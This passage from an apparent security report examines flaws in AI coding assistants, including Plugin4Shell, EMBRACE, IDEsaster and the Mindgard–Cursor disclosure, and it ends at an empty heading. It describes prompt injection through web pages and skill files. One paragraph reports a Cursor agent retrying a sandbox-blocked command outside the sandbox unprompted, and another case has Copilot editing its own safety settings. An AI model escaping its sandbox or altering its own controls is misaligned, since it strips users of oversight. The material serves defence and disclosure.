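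Command filters can fail for a related reason, because the shell may accept more kinds of command than the filter checks. Cursor let users list the commands that its agent could run without asking. Before version 2.3, however, the check covered only separate programs and missed *built-ins*, which are commands the shell carries out itself. The agent could therefore run built-ins without asking even when the user's list was empty (CVE-2026-22708).

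The usual fixes for command injection don't fully work for an agent's terminal tool. When a server address or file name is inserted into a fixed command, the developer can close the hole completely by sanitizing the input or passing it separately. A terminal tool is meant to run whole commands that the model composes, so there is no trusted command to protect from outside input. Sanitizing cannot distinguish a legitimate deletion from a planted one if both are valid commands, so the fix has to limit which files, networks and credentials the command can reach. Vulnerability databases can file both problems under command injection, and readers have to check an advisory's description to know whether a complete fix is possible.

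### Built-in browsers that exposed local files

Several assistants now include a web browser so the agent can preview an application or read documentation. In October 2026 the security firm Forever Security published flaws in five of these browsers under the name EMBRACE. As Zorz (2026) explains in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, an ordinary browser treats every page as hostile: a page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser itself controls what the address bar shows. The makers had loosened their built-in browsers so that the assistant could work more closely with pages, and each of the five products no longer enforced one of those rules.

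| Product | What the browser allowed | Position at the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | A local page could read any file on the machine | No fix; OpenAI had not answered the July report |
| VS Code | A local page's background script could read any file | No fix; Microsoft had declined the September report |
| Claude Desktop | As in VS Code | Anthropic had declined this report but accepted another firm's a day later; neither Anthropic nor the finders had said whether a fix existed |
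| Cursor | A web page could pass content to the agent, which led to commands | Cursor fixed it on 1 October without an advisory |
| GitHub Copilot | A page could display a false address | GitHub fixed it on 13 October, before the finders reported it |

The file-reading flaws had two causes. Codex did not confine local pages to the project folder. VS Code and Claude Desktop did, but their limit did not cover *web workers*, which are scripts that a page can run in the background. One click on a local page was enough to exploit the flaws. In the researchers' scenario, the assistant supplied the link while setting up an unfamiliar project, so the link appeared to come from a trusted helper. On the test machine, the researchers collected SSH keys, which can give access to other computers, along with package-registry credentials and private documents.

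In Cursor, a page could hide an instruction for the agent behind a harmless-looking button, and the developer then had to approve the resulting command with a single keypress. Cursor's *sandbox*, which restricts what a command can touch, blocked the command. The agent then tried again outside the sandbox, as a person fixing a broken installation might, although nothing on the page had suggested this. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* that the attack's success varied with the model in use. Copilot's false address was a simpler problem that could lead both the developer and the agent to mistake a malicious page for GitHub's login page.

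Microsoft and Anthropic declined the file-reading reports, arguing that the developer had already agreed to trust the project folder. That argument has some force, since a trusted project can often run code anyway. But both products confined local pages to the project folder, and that limit fails its purpose if a background script can ignore it. Gal Weizman of Forever Security adds that "not trusting a project inside an AI harness makes it unusable", so developers click to accept. Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents and profits from alarming findings, as Cornelißen remarks, but it documented the technical details well enough for others to follow.

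Other researchers had reached the same diagnosis. In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* described attacks on browsers with built-in agents, including leaks of data between websites. The security firm compared them to attacks that web developers had spent years learning to stop. A University of Washington team that studied similar products traces the same-origin policy back to 1995. In both settings, the makers removed a barrier to help the agent, and the old attacks worked again. They can restore the rules in the browser itself. Until they do, developers can open local pages from unfamiliar projects in an ordinary browser, which restricts those pages much more.

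### Model files and AI libraries

A team that runs its own model also faces an older risk when it loads the model file. Saving a model *serialises* it, which means converting the objects in memory to a file, and loading reverses the process. Many Python libraries have used pickle, a format whose files contain instructions for rebuilding the objects. Those instructions can call other functions, so loading a stranger's pickle file can run the stranger's code. The code runs with the permissions of whoever loads the file, for example on a test server that may hold customer data or credentials for the production system. CWE's general entry for this error, deserialisation of untrusted data, also covers many programs unrelated to AI.

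Library makers can reduce the danger by restricting what model files can do when loaded. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, the machine-learning library PyTorch has by default blocked most of what a pickle file can do. Earlier versions offered this restricted mode as an option, but a flaw in it, CVE-2025-32434, still allowed code to run. Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, avoids the problem more thoroughly by storing only the model's numbers and a description of them. Users can choose this format where the publisher offers it. A file can be unsafe to load even if its hash matches. Using a safe format also does not make the model's answers trustworthy.

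### What the IDEsaster survey adds

IDEsaster, Marzouk's December 2025 survey of AI code editors, covers more than 30 flaws in products including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. An *IDE*, or integrated development environment, is an editor with tools for running and testing code. Of the flaws, 24 received CVE IDs. Marzouk argues that they arise because makers "effectively ignore the base software" when they consider possible attacks. Makers treat the editor's old features as safe because they have been there for years, although nobody designed them for an agent that strangers can influence.

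Three groups of attack illustrate this. The first used the automatic schema download also used in RoguePilot. The second changed editor settings so that a routine feature, such as checking PHP code, started a program the attacker chose. The third did much the same through the files that describe a workspace. The last two groups needed an assistant that could write files without approval, so the figures describe some configurations better than others. A team that required approval for each edit would have been less exposed to them, provided someone read the edits.

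The survey's count of CVE IDs reflects the makers' decisions as well as the number of weaknesses. For the schema attack, Cursor, Roo Code and Junie each received a CVE ID, Copilot and Kiro received none, and Anthropic dealt with Claude Code's version through a security warning. The survey also includes CVE-2025-53773, the Copilot flaw in which the assistant changed its own settings. According to the Embrace The Red post, Marzouk apparently found that flaw in parallel, so adding the survey's total to other lists would count some flaws twice.

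The survey also covers only one researcher's selection of products and techniques. Several of the editors share code. Cursor and Windsurf, for example, are both modified versions of VS Code, so one inherited feature can produce the same flaw in each. The survey is good evidence that the combination of planted text, automatic approval and old editor features was widespread in 2025. It does not show what share of all AI components had such flaws, how often criminals used them, or how vulnerable the current versions are. The practical lesson for makers is probably to list every editor feature that an agent can trigger by writing a file, and to check what each one does.

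### How much of this is old

Software makers knew about five of the seven root causes in the table below before coding assistants existed. Assistants made them easier to reach by opening unfamiliar projects, following links, connecting to outside servers and working around obstacles. The Copilot settings flaw broke an old principle in a new way. Only the automatic use of outsiders' text as a prompt depends on how language models work. Nobody can yet make a model immune to such text, but the platform can remove the automatic step.

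| Root cause | Case | New or long known | Where a repair can be made |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant can change its own safety settings | CVE-2025-53773, GitHub Copilot | Old principle, new kind of program | Assistant: block edits to the files that control it |
| The platform sends outsiders' text to the assistant as a prompt | RoguePilot, GitHub Codespaces | New | Platform: wait for a user's request; limit the token and the ways out |
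| Project code runs before the user trusts the folder | CVE-2025-65099, Claude Code | Long known | Assistant: start no project code before the dialog |
| A local service accepts any connection | CVE-2025-52882, Claude Code extensions | Long known | Extension: require a secret from each caller |
| Outside input reaches a shell | CVE-2025-61591, Cursor | Long known; commands that the model writes are a newer problem | Code that builds the command; for the model's own commands, limits on the shell's reach |
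| A built-in browser relaxes the usual rules | EMBRACE, five products | Long known | Browser: apply the rules to pages and their background scripts |
| Loading a model file runs code | CVE-2025-32434, PyTorch | Long known | Library: restrict loading; user: choose a format without code |

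## How flaws arise in the delivery of plugins, skills and extensions

Most of the flaws described so far were in code that an assistant's maker wrote. Add-ons bring in other people's code and instructions, both at installation and through later updates, which arrive the same way. If something goes wrong during delivery, harmful code can reach a developer's machine even though the version someone reviewed was harmless.

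### From the author's repository to the developer's machine

A plugin's author usually keeps it in a Git repository. Git, the program most developers use to track changes, gives each saved state, or *commit*, its own 40-character hash. GitHub defines a *marketplace* for Copilot's command-line agent as a registry of plugins that users can browse and install from. Often it is little more than a catalogue file that gives an address for each plugin. Some addresses point to the marketplace's own repository and others to the author's, so an author may still control the code after the marketplace has listed it.

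| Stage | What it should guarantee | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Author's repository | The code comes from the named author | A stolen account, a change of owner, a dishonest author |
| Marketplace review | Someone examined one version and found no harm in it | Reviewers miss something, or nobody reviews at all |
| Pinned commit | Every installation gets the version that passed review | The entry has no pin, or the pin names a bad version |
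| Installation | The files on the disk are the pinned files | The agent doesn't compare them with the pin |
| Background update | Repairs arrive quickly, and only after a new review | A bad release arrives just as quickly |

Pins are optional in Copilot's catalogues. According to GitHub's reference for the command-line agent, an entry may give a full commit hash or only the name of a branch or tag. An entry that names a branch delivers whatever the author last added to that branch. Users can also install a plugin directly from a Git address, and the command that adds a single skill does not use a marketplace.

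Vaughan (2026) reports in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Cursor's maker Anysphere and the hosting company Vercel published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for packaging skills and MCP server settings, on 6 August 2026. The format lets a single plugin, including a malicious one, work in several assistants. Its description file has fields for a name, version and author but none for a hash. That is reasonable, since an author who turned malicious could rewrite the hash too, but it means the catalogue must pin each plugin to a hash and the agent must check it.

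Company administrators can also install plugins that developers didn't choose. In May 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced a preview feature that lets administrators do this automatically for every Copilot command-line user in the enterprise. A company can then enforce a reviewed list of plugins from one place, but a mistake in that list reaches all of those users.

### Plugin4Shell

In May 2026, researchers at Air Security, a firm that sells protection for AI agents, found that four widely used agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) did not enforce their pins. The firm told the agents' makers in June and published the flaw as Plugin4Shell on 17 September.

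Each agent requested the pinned commit and then installed whatever Git had placed in the working folder, without checking that the two matched. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) traces the problem to the fact that Git allows a branch name to look exactly like a commit hash, and when a string matches both, Git resolves it to the branch. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make the agent install different code and still report a clean installation at the pinned commit. In Gemini CLI, a mix-up between a different pair of names had the same result.

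The attack worked because the agents used the hash only to look up the code and never checked that what arrived matched it. The attacker therefore did not need to forge a commit with the same hash, which would be extremely hard. Constantin describes a one-line fix in which the agent, after fetching the code, checks which commit is on disk and stops if it differs from the pinned one. Package managers have long made this kind of comparison. No marketplace can make it for the agent, because the mix-up happens on the developer's machine after the marketplace has done its part.

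According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, and each update repeats the same faulty step. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore get substituted code into a copy that a developer had installed months earlier, but only when the marketplace moved its pin to a newer version. Air Security calls this "zero-click" because the developer does nothing.

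Copilot updates fewer plugins automatically by default. It updates plugins from its built-in marketplace when a session starts in a trusted folder, but updates those from marketplaces the user has added only if the user or an administrator turns this on. A project's settings file cannot turn it on, so opening a stranger's repository does not change how plugins update.

Plugins stored on GitHub were not open to the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, because GitHub rejects branch names that consist of 40 hexadecimal characters, the form of a commit hash. Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow such names, so a company that used only reviewed and pinned plugins could still have been exposed if one of them came from such a server.

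Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared Air Security's account with the makers' own pages in late September and found that the makers' responses varied widely.

| Agent | Maker's response | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed a fix to the researchers on 17 June | Fixed in version 2.1.179, whose release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | OpenAI listed the new check in its changelog; Air Security verified it on 12 August | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
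| GitHub Copilot | GitHub pointed to its ban on branches that imitate hashes | No published fix in September, and none in the release notes of 25–28 November |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it had deprecated the product | Google will not fix it and directs users to its newer agent, Antigravity |

IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's argument that its platform blocks branches and tags that imitate commit hashes, and the researchers' reply that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. GitHub's argument is valid for its own platform, but its Copilot reference supports the researchers, since it allows any Git address as a source. In late October that reference still said that branch moves don't affect pinned installs, with no exception for other hosts. Unless GitHub had added the check without announcing it, that statement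 was wrong for a plugin hosted on Bitbucket.

GitHub may have fixed this flaw in Copilot CLI without announcing it. The late-November entries in Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) list several plugin and marketplace changes but don't mention a comparison with the pinned commit. An earlier release could have added one, and Anthropic fixed the same flaw without mentioning it in its release notes. For now, Copilot customers would do best to assume that pins are reliable only for plugins stored on GitHub, and to check where each of their plugins comes from.

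Google's answer is to move users to Antigravity, which, according to Help Net Security, was "built without the plugin pinning system this attack relies on." Moving removes the faulty check, but also the promise that an installed plugin will stay at one reviewed version.

An organisation that relies on CVE alerts would not have heard about this flaw. As of 18 September, it had no CVE ID, and none of the four makers had published an advisory. Digital Matters recommends controlling who may add plugin sources, which helps even where no fix exists.

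### When a skill changes hands

To use Plugin4Shell, an attacker needs a repository that users already trust. One way to get one is to publish a useful plugin, wait for people to adopt it and then change it. Air Security says a plugin it built for earlier research spread to more than 26,000 agents before someone removed it. Another way is to take over a repository from its author, which the firm calls SkillJacking. Its research found 925 hijacked skills in active use and put their reach at 134,000 agents.

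That works out at about 145 agents per skill, although a few popular skills may well account for most of the total. Help Net Security gives no method for the figures, and "hijacked" could mean either that the new owners had changed the skills or only that they were able to. Air Security also has a commercial interest, and says that customers of its own marketplace and filter were not affected by Plugin4Shell. Its figures are a good reason to check who now owns a skill's repository, but a poor basis for estimating how many developers were harmed.

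A working pin prevents a new owner from altering the installed version of an extension. But the next update will come from the new owner, and a reviewer who reads only the differences between the two versions may not notice that a different person submitted it. Stolen publishing rights cause the same problem even though the extension's address stays the same. Pillar Security describes an attack in which an AI agent stole marketplace credentials from the security company Aqua and used them to publish a malicious VS Code extension. The tampered Claude Code extension of October 2026 also appeared under a name users knew.

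### Malicious from the start, and missing altogether

Some skills are harmful from their first release. The security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills in its first audit of the ClawHub registry, and the count later rose to at least 824. That would be a little under 2% of the 48,682 skills that Li and colleagues counted there in March 2026, though the counts come from different dates and the true share may be higher because 824 is a minimum. Developers who search for skills by task may face more risk in some searches than in others, since attackers have reason to imitate what people look for.

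Pinning does not help with these skills because it would deliver the same malicious version every time. Only review before listing or removal afterward protects users, and removing a skill from the registry does not necessarily delete copies already installed.

Koi also found that four AI code editors, Cursor, Windsurf, Trae and Google's Antigravity, recommended some extensions that did not exist in Open VSX, the registry they install from. The editors are modified versions of VS Code and had inherited Microsoft's list of recommended extensions, which refers to Microsoft's own marketplace. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* explains that anyone could have registered the unused names and uploaded an extension under them. The editor might then have recommended a stranger's code to a developer with the PostgreSQL database installed.

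To test whether people would accept such a recommendation, Koi uploaded a placeholder under the PostgreSQL extension's name. More than 500 installations followed, a high number for an extension whose main attraction was its name, though some users may have found it by searching. Cursor, Windsurf and Google released fixes. The Eclipse Foundation, which maintains Open VSX, removed unofficial contributors and added protections across the registry. Cybersecurity Help lists no response from Trae.

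The error was reusing one registry's list of trusted names in another. A name can be trusted only in the registry that controls who may use it. The makers could have caught the problem by checking that each recommended extension existed in Open VSX and belonged to the expected publisher. This check requires no knowledge of AI.

### Whether review and pinning are enough

Reviewing plugins and pinning their versions is a stronger defence than these failures suggest. In Plugin4Shell the pins did not work, in Open VSX there was no extension to review, and the ClawHub skills got past whatever checks the registry made. If a competent reviewer reads a plugin and the agent installs only that version, neither a dishonest author nor someone who steals the author's password can change it unnoticed. For a plugin that consists entirely of code in one repository, this is about as much assurance as developers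 get for any other dependency.

Many plugins contain more than code, however. A skill's instructions are written in plain language, and Red Hat (2026), in advice on securing Claude Code plugins, calls them the one part of a plugin that has no automated defence. A person can read them but cannot easily predict what a model will do with them in a particular project. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* examines how marketplace skills that teach an agent to manage dependencies can influence which packages it installs. An instruction to prefer a certain package may look like ordinary advice, so a reviewer would have to check the package as well, and the package can change later.

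Experiments suggest that agents follow such instructions readily. Yang and colleagues, whose August 2026 study Vaughan summarises, tested 2,826 hostile skill files covering 11 categories of attacker behaviour from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The attacks succeeded 95.5–96.1% of the time on Gemini CLI and 71.6–74.0% on Qwen Code, a similar agent from Alibaba. These rates apply once a hostile skill is installed and do not measure how many skills are hostile. Because the rates differ between agents, a reviewer who tries out a skill in one assistant has not tested it for another.

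Kapner and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss earlier research, noting that the Skill-Inject benchmark measures how agents respond to planted skill instructions, not how common such skills are in marketplaces. To measure how common they are, other researchers classified 31,132 skills with fixed rules and a language model, then checked the method against 200 hand-labelled skills. Counts from such studies, like the totals in security firms' audits, depend on what the classifier treats as a vulnerability.

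Pins do not cover the hosted model that follows the instructions, and neither review nor pinning covers content that a plugin fetches while it runs. A plugin may contain only the address of a remote MCP server, in which case review and pinning cover only that address. Red Hat notes that the server's operator can change what it returns without a commit, a review or an automated test.

Locally run MCP servers are easier to control, but pinning the plugin does not pin the packages it starts, so the plugin's settings also need to name a version for each of them. Kapner and colleagues recommend a *lockfile*, which records the exact version of everything installed, for those packages' dependencies. They also note that npm can reuse a copy already on the machine, so two developers with identical settings may run different versions for some time. Anyone investigating a bad release has to check which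 versions each machine ran.

In Copilot's command-line agent, a skill in the open project takes precedence over a plugin's skill with the same name, and GitHub says the agent silently ignores the plugin's version. This is useful for a team that wants to adapt a shared skill. But if the project comes from a stranger, its author can replace a reviewed skill by giving another skill the same name, and the list of installed plugins will not change.

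Pinning can also delay security fixes, since a plugin fixed at one commit does not receive them until someone reviews a newer version and moves the pin. An organisation that pins everything and then stops reviewing will keep every flaw in the versions it has already accepted.

The payments company's record contains one add-on of each kind. Its test-writing skill is a reviewed copy at a known commit. If the company keeps that copy in its own repository, a new owner of the original cannot change it, but someone still has to watch for fixes to the original. The ticket connector has no fixed version, so the company should pin one and add a lockfile. It will then know which code fetches the tickets, but the tickets will still contain whatever customers write.

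## Reporting a flaw to those who can fix it

Suppose a tester at the payments company finds that a sentence in a customer's ticket can make Larkspur send source code to an outside address. The author of the ticket connector, Larkspur's maker (which also provides the model) and the company that runs the ticket system might each be able to change something. The tester has to work out which of them can fix the flaw, find a private way to reach them, describe the flaw well enough for them to reproduce it, agree on a publication date and then publish. Reporters of ordinary flaws follow the same steps, but an AI component makes most of them harder.

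### Deciding who can make the repair

The simplest way to find who can fix a flaw is to swap components and repeat the test. If the planted sentence still works from a project file when the connector is off, the connector's author can do little about it. If it works with two different models, either provider could make its model more resistant, but the weakness is probably in what Larkspur lets any model do. If the attack fails once the tester withdraws one permission, the fix depends on who granted it. The maker can change a risky default, but the company has to fix a setting it loosened itself.

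A tester can easily report a flaw to the wrong party. In the tests by Li and colleagues, for example, fixing the skills would not have stopped most of the attacks. Where two parties could each reduce the harm, the tester should report to both and tell each about the other. Otherwise, one may publish a fix that reveals the flaw in the other's product.

### Finding a channel

A maker that wants reports usually publishes an address in *security.txt*, a file at a standard place on its website, or runs a programme on a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. A *bug bounty* pays for valid reports, while a *vulnerability disclosure programme* accepts them without paying. For a plugin or skill, the code repository may offer a private form, which is much better than a public issue because attackers can read public issues too.

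Many AI companies offer no channel for reporting flaws. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) looked for the reporting policies of 264 companies taken from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They checked security.txt records, bounty platforms, web searches and each company's own site, and found no reporting channel for 96 companies (36%). About 40% ran a bounty, 16% ran a programme without rewards, and 21 companies gave only a contact address.

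The team then searched the 168 policies it had found for mentions of AI vulnerabilities, and only 48 companies (18% of the sample) had one. Two researchers independently labelled 100 passages from these policies and agreed closely (kappa = 0.82), then one of them labelled the rest. The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some common types of report. *Jailbreaking* means getting a model to break its maker's rules about what it may produce.

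| Type of report | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Theft of the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

The percentages quoted from this study, 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaking, are therefore based on 14 and 11 mentions respectively. Most companies in the sample stated no position on either. Among those that excluded jailbreaking, Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete defence may not be feasible. Others rejected reports that showed no security impact or that they could not reproduce.

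Where policies defined AI flaws by their effect, such as an unauthorised action or a leak between customers, companies accepted them 91% of the time. So the tester would do better to call the report "A support ticket can make Larkspur upload source code" than "Prompt injection in Larkspur". Both titles are accurate, but with the first, the person who initially reads the report at the maker can't mistake it for a complaint about the model's tone.

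Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles. The 46 *proactive* companies (17%) explain how to report AI flaws. They include Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, as well as eight companies, such as OpenAI and GitHub, that sent AI issues to a separate channel without rewards. The 115 *silent* companies (44%) have a policy that does not address AI. A silent policy does not necessarily mean a company refuses to handle AI flaws, since Cursor was in this group and had already patched a prompt-injection flaw. The 103 *restrictive* companies (39%) either have no reporting channel (96) or rule out AI reports (seven, including Tripadvisor).

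The team read policies but did not send test reports, so the study doesn't show how makers respond in practice. Gartner's lists favour established products, so the sample leaves out developers of small plugins and skills, who are probably harder to reach than the companies in it.

Policies were also changing quickly when the data ended in August 2025. Google was then using its abuse programme for some AI reports. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Google had a reward programme specifically for AI, which accepted three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defined. OpenAI took reports of vulnerabilities through Bugcrowd and reports of harmful content through its own form, and some problems fitted both. Anthropic took vulnerability reports through HackerOne, where reporters could remain anonymous, while its bounty for attacks on model safeguards was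 by invitation only.

The policy can also protect the reporter through a *safe harbour* clause, in which the company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research. Two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI had such a clause, compared with 18% of the others. Policies that mentioned AI were also about twice as likely to include a response time.

### What the report has to contain

Any vulnerability report needs to name the product and its version, describe the effect and give the steps to reproduce it. For an AI component this is often not enough, because the same version can behave differently with another model, another setting or on another attempt. The developers Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted to know the model, its version, the location and how the reporter had accessed it. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's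 website or API, or inside products such as Cursor. Most reporting forms had a field only for the model's name.

The tester's report on Larkspur might add these details:

| Detail | Entry | Why the maker needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "Larkspur Large"; version not shown; tests on 20 November, 14:00–16:00 UTC | The time lets the maker look up which version was running |
| Access route | Editor extension 4.3.0, company account, Germany | Other routes may have other filters |
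| Settings | Python allowed without asking; web access on; ticket connector 2.0.6 | The attack may need one of these |
| Attempts | 14 successes in 40, each in a new session | Shows that one failed attempt proves little |
| Session identifiers | Listed for all 40 | The maker can find the logs |
| Expected behaviour | Larkspur should ask before sending files to a new address | Separates the flaw from the intended design |
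| Other recipients | Connector's author, told the same day | Lets the parties coordinate |
| Publication and attacks | Nothing published; no sign of attacks | Affects how urgently the maker must act |

The number of attempts is the easiest detail to leave out of a report. An attack that succeeds in 14 of 40 attempts works about 35% of the time. If the maker tries it twice, there is a 42% chance (0.65²) that both attempts fail, and the maker may well close the report as impossible to reproduce. With ten attempts, the chance that all of them fail falls to about 1%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the maker uses the same model and settings, which is why the other rows matter.

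Reporters should state which details they don't know. An outsider usually can't tell whether a flaw comes from the training data, the maker's hidden instructions or a filter, and a confident guess may lead engineers to look in the wrong place. Some companies also ask reporters to disclose any use of AI in preparing the report, or to suggest a fix.

### Sending one report to several parties

Several assistants may share a weakness because they use the same model or their makers copied the same design, and a report to one maker may not reach the others. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI companies, security coordinators and public databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including people who send such reports and people who receive them.

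They found five problems. Many AI researchers did not know which reporting systems existed. It was hard to tell what each system accepted, and the systems classified flaws in incompatible ways. Their forms ranged from 7 fields to 53 and often left out what engineers need. There was little sign that companies shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Few systems gave instructions for handling material that is illegal even to possess, such as AI-generated sexual images of children.

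FLARE-AI, the team's open-source reporting form, first asks whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw deliberately, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form sends the reporter to specialised authorities and accepts no further information. Otherwise, it shows only the fields that fit the answers. Six fields are required, and reporters can fill in up to 30.

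The form then produces a machine-readable file. The reporter can download it and send it personally, or have the system send it to recipients chosen from a list of AI companies, government agencies, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI does not need to keep a copy, which matters because a central store of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target for attackers.

Flaws can be reported to CERT/CC, among others. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that these reports enter VINCE, the platform the centre already uses for software vulnerabilities. Specialists from the centre and the university's AI security response team review each report. If they think it warrants action, they contact the makers involved and arrange disclosure, and they can issue CVE IDs and public notes. They can also ask whether other products share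 the weakness, which a reporter who has tested one assistant may be unable to check.

The form may be more useful than the evidence so far can show. Security researchers tried early versions by filing flaws they had already found, and the team then corrected confusing wording. The team has not yet measured whether the system brings in more reports or faster repairs. It has also left for future work flaws that spread along the AI supply chain, for example from a base model to its modified copies.

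Some recipients are databases that publish the reports they receive. If a flaw has no fix yet, the tester should send the report only to the makers and a coordinator, and wait until the agreed date to send it to a public database.

### Agreeing on a date

The *embargo* is the period during which the reporter and the maker keep a flaw private. For ordinary software, 90 days is a common limit, and CERT/CC's default is 45 days. Among the cases in earlier sections, Microsoft repaired the Copilot settings flaw about six weeks after the report, and Air Security gave the makers of four agents about three months before it published Plugin4Shell.

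AI makers and researchers have not agreed on how long to wait before publishing a flaw. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* describes a wide range of expectations in the AI community, including disagreement about what it means to fix a flaw. If a maker can only make an attack less likely, an agreement to publish "once you have fixed it" may never take effect. It is better to agree on a date and a specific change, for example that by 15 January the product will ask the user before it sends files to a new address.

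How long a reporter should keep a flaw secret depends mostly on how the fix will reach users. The maker of a hosted service can fix it for everyone at once, so a few weeks may be enough. Users have to install a new version of an extension, so the reporter might publish a short notice with the release and the technical details later. Nobody can recall copies of a downloadable model file, so extra months of secrecy may achieve little once the maker has warned users. If several makers' products have the flaw, the slowest maker will tend to ask for more time, and a coordinator can help set one date for all. Evidence that attackers already use the flaw is a reason to shorten any of these periods.

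CERT/CC finds that small or young companies often have no one ready to handle a report, and compares their reactions to the stages of grief, beginning with denial and anger. A reporter can save time by proposing a disclosure date in the first message and saying what will happen if nobody replies.

### The flaw that Mindgard reported to Cursor

On 14 July 2026 the AI security firm Mindgard published a flaw in Cursor's Windows editor that it had reported 211 days earlier. When the editor opened a project, it looked for the Git program in several places, including the project folder. A stranger's project could include a program with Git's name, and Cursor would run it with the developer's permissions without asking first. The flaw did not involve the language model. The dates before publication come from Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*.

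| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | Mindgard finds the flaw and writes to the address in Cursor's security.txt |
| 18 December | Mindgard asks Cursor to confirm receipt |
| 13 January 2026 | Mindgard asks publicly on LinkedIn for a contact at Cursor |
| 15 January | Cursor's head of security replies that an automated invitation to its HackerOne programme had failed; Mindgard submits the report there |
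| 16 January | Reviewers close the report as "informative" and out of scope; Mindgard objects, and HackerOne reproduces the flaw and reopens the report |
| 20 January | HackerOne confirms that Cursor has the report |
| 16 February – 1 April | Mindgard asks for news four times and receives none from Cursor |
| 1 June | Mindgard tells HackerOne that it intends to publish |
| 14 July | Mindgard publishes full details |
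| 15 July | Cursor responds on its forum |
| 17 July | The security firm VulnCheck publishes a CVE record for the flaw |
| August | Cursor confirms a repair and tells users to install version 3.13.25 or later |

Cursor was handling other reports during these months. The Hacker News' *Cursor Flaw Lets Malicious Cloned Repositories Trigger Windows Code Execution* (2026) notes that on 13 February Cursor published an advisory for a different Git-related flaw, which another firm had reported and Cursor had fixed. Three days later Mindgard asked about its own report and got no answer. Mindgard wondered whether AI-assisted research was overloading bounty programmes, but Cursor has not given that as the reason.

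In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), Cursor argued that customers are responsible for choosing which repositories to open, so flaws that need a malicious file already in the project generally fall outside its bug bounty. It described the risk as narrow and pointed to Workspace Trust, a setting that opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode. It also admitted that it had failed to respond to Mindgard in good time.

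Mindgard replied in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that customers can take responsibility only for decisions the software shows them. Developers open strangers' repositories every day to read them, and Cursor gave no sign that opening one would run a program. Workspace Trust was off by default, and its restricted mode disabled the AI features that people use Cursor for. Mindgard also argued that Cursor had conflated rewarding a report with fixing the flaw. A company may decide which reports earn a reward, but its customers need the fix either way.

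That seems right to me as a matter of ordinary security practice, and the history supports it. 

Git Credential Manager Core, a Microsoft-backed login tool for Git, had the same weakness in 2020, and its developers treated it as a vulnerability and fixed it.

The argument against publishing is that Mindgard gave attackers a simple technique before users had a confirmed fix. Mindgard said Cursor had more than seven million users. It could have set a deadline in January instead of waiting until June to say it intended to publish. Its timeline also shows no contact with CERT/CC, which might have got an answer where HackerOne did not. A vaguer warning would have helped little, though, because the flaw was so simple that almost any useful description would have revealed it.

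The argument for publishing is stronger. HackerOne had reproduced the flaw, Cursor had known about it for months, and users could not protect themselves without knowing about it. In its post, Mindgard explained how to block such programs on managed computers and recommended opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment. According to The Hacker News, another security firm, Cymulate, had already published the same weakness in June, in tools from GitHub, Google, OpenAI and Cursor itself.

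Mindgard made one avoidable mistake: it did not test the current version of Cursor on the morning it published. Its latest test, on 30 April, used version 3.2.16, and by 10 July Cursor had released version 3.11. *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that Cursor had repaired the flaw shortly before Mindgard published. A customer on Cursor's forum cited press reports that dated the repair to 13 July, one day before publication. Cursor's own post of 15 July mentioned no repair. Mindgard could have settled whether the flaw was still present by testing the current version, and Cursor could have done so by naming the repaired version.

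In the forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, the same customer explained that their security team had paused the use of Cursor because it could find no official statement to check. Cursor then confirmed that it had changed how the editor finds Git, and promised to work on how it communicates such issues. Progress so far looks mixed. In August, *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Cursor had fixed another flaw within three days of receiving a report about it, but had closed that report as informative and issued no advisory.

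### When the law requires the maker to report

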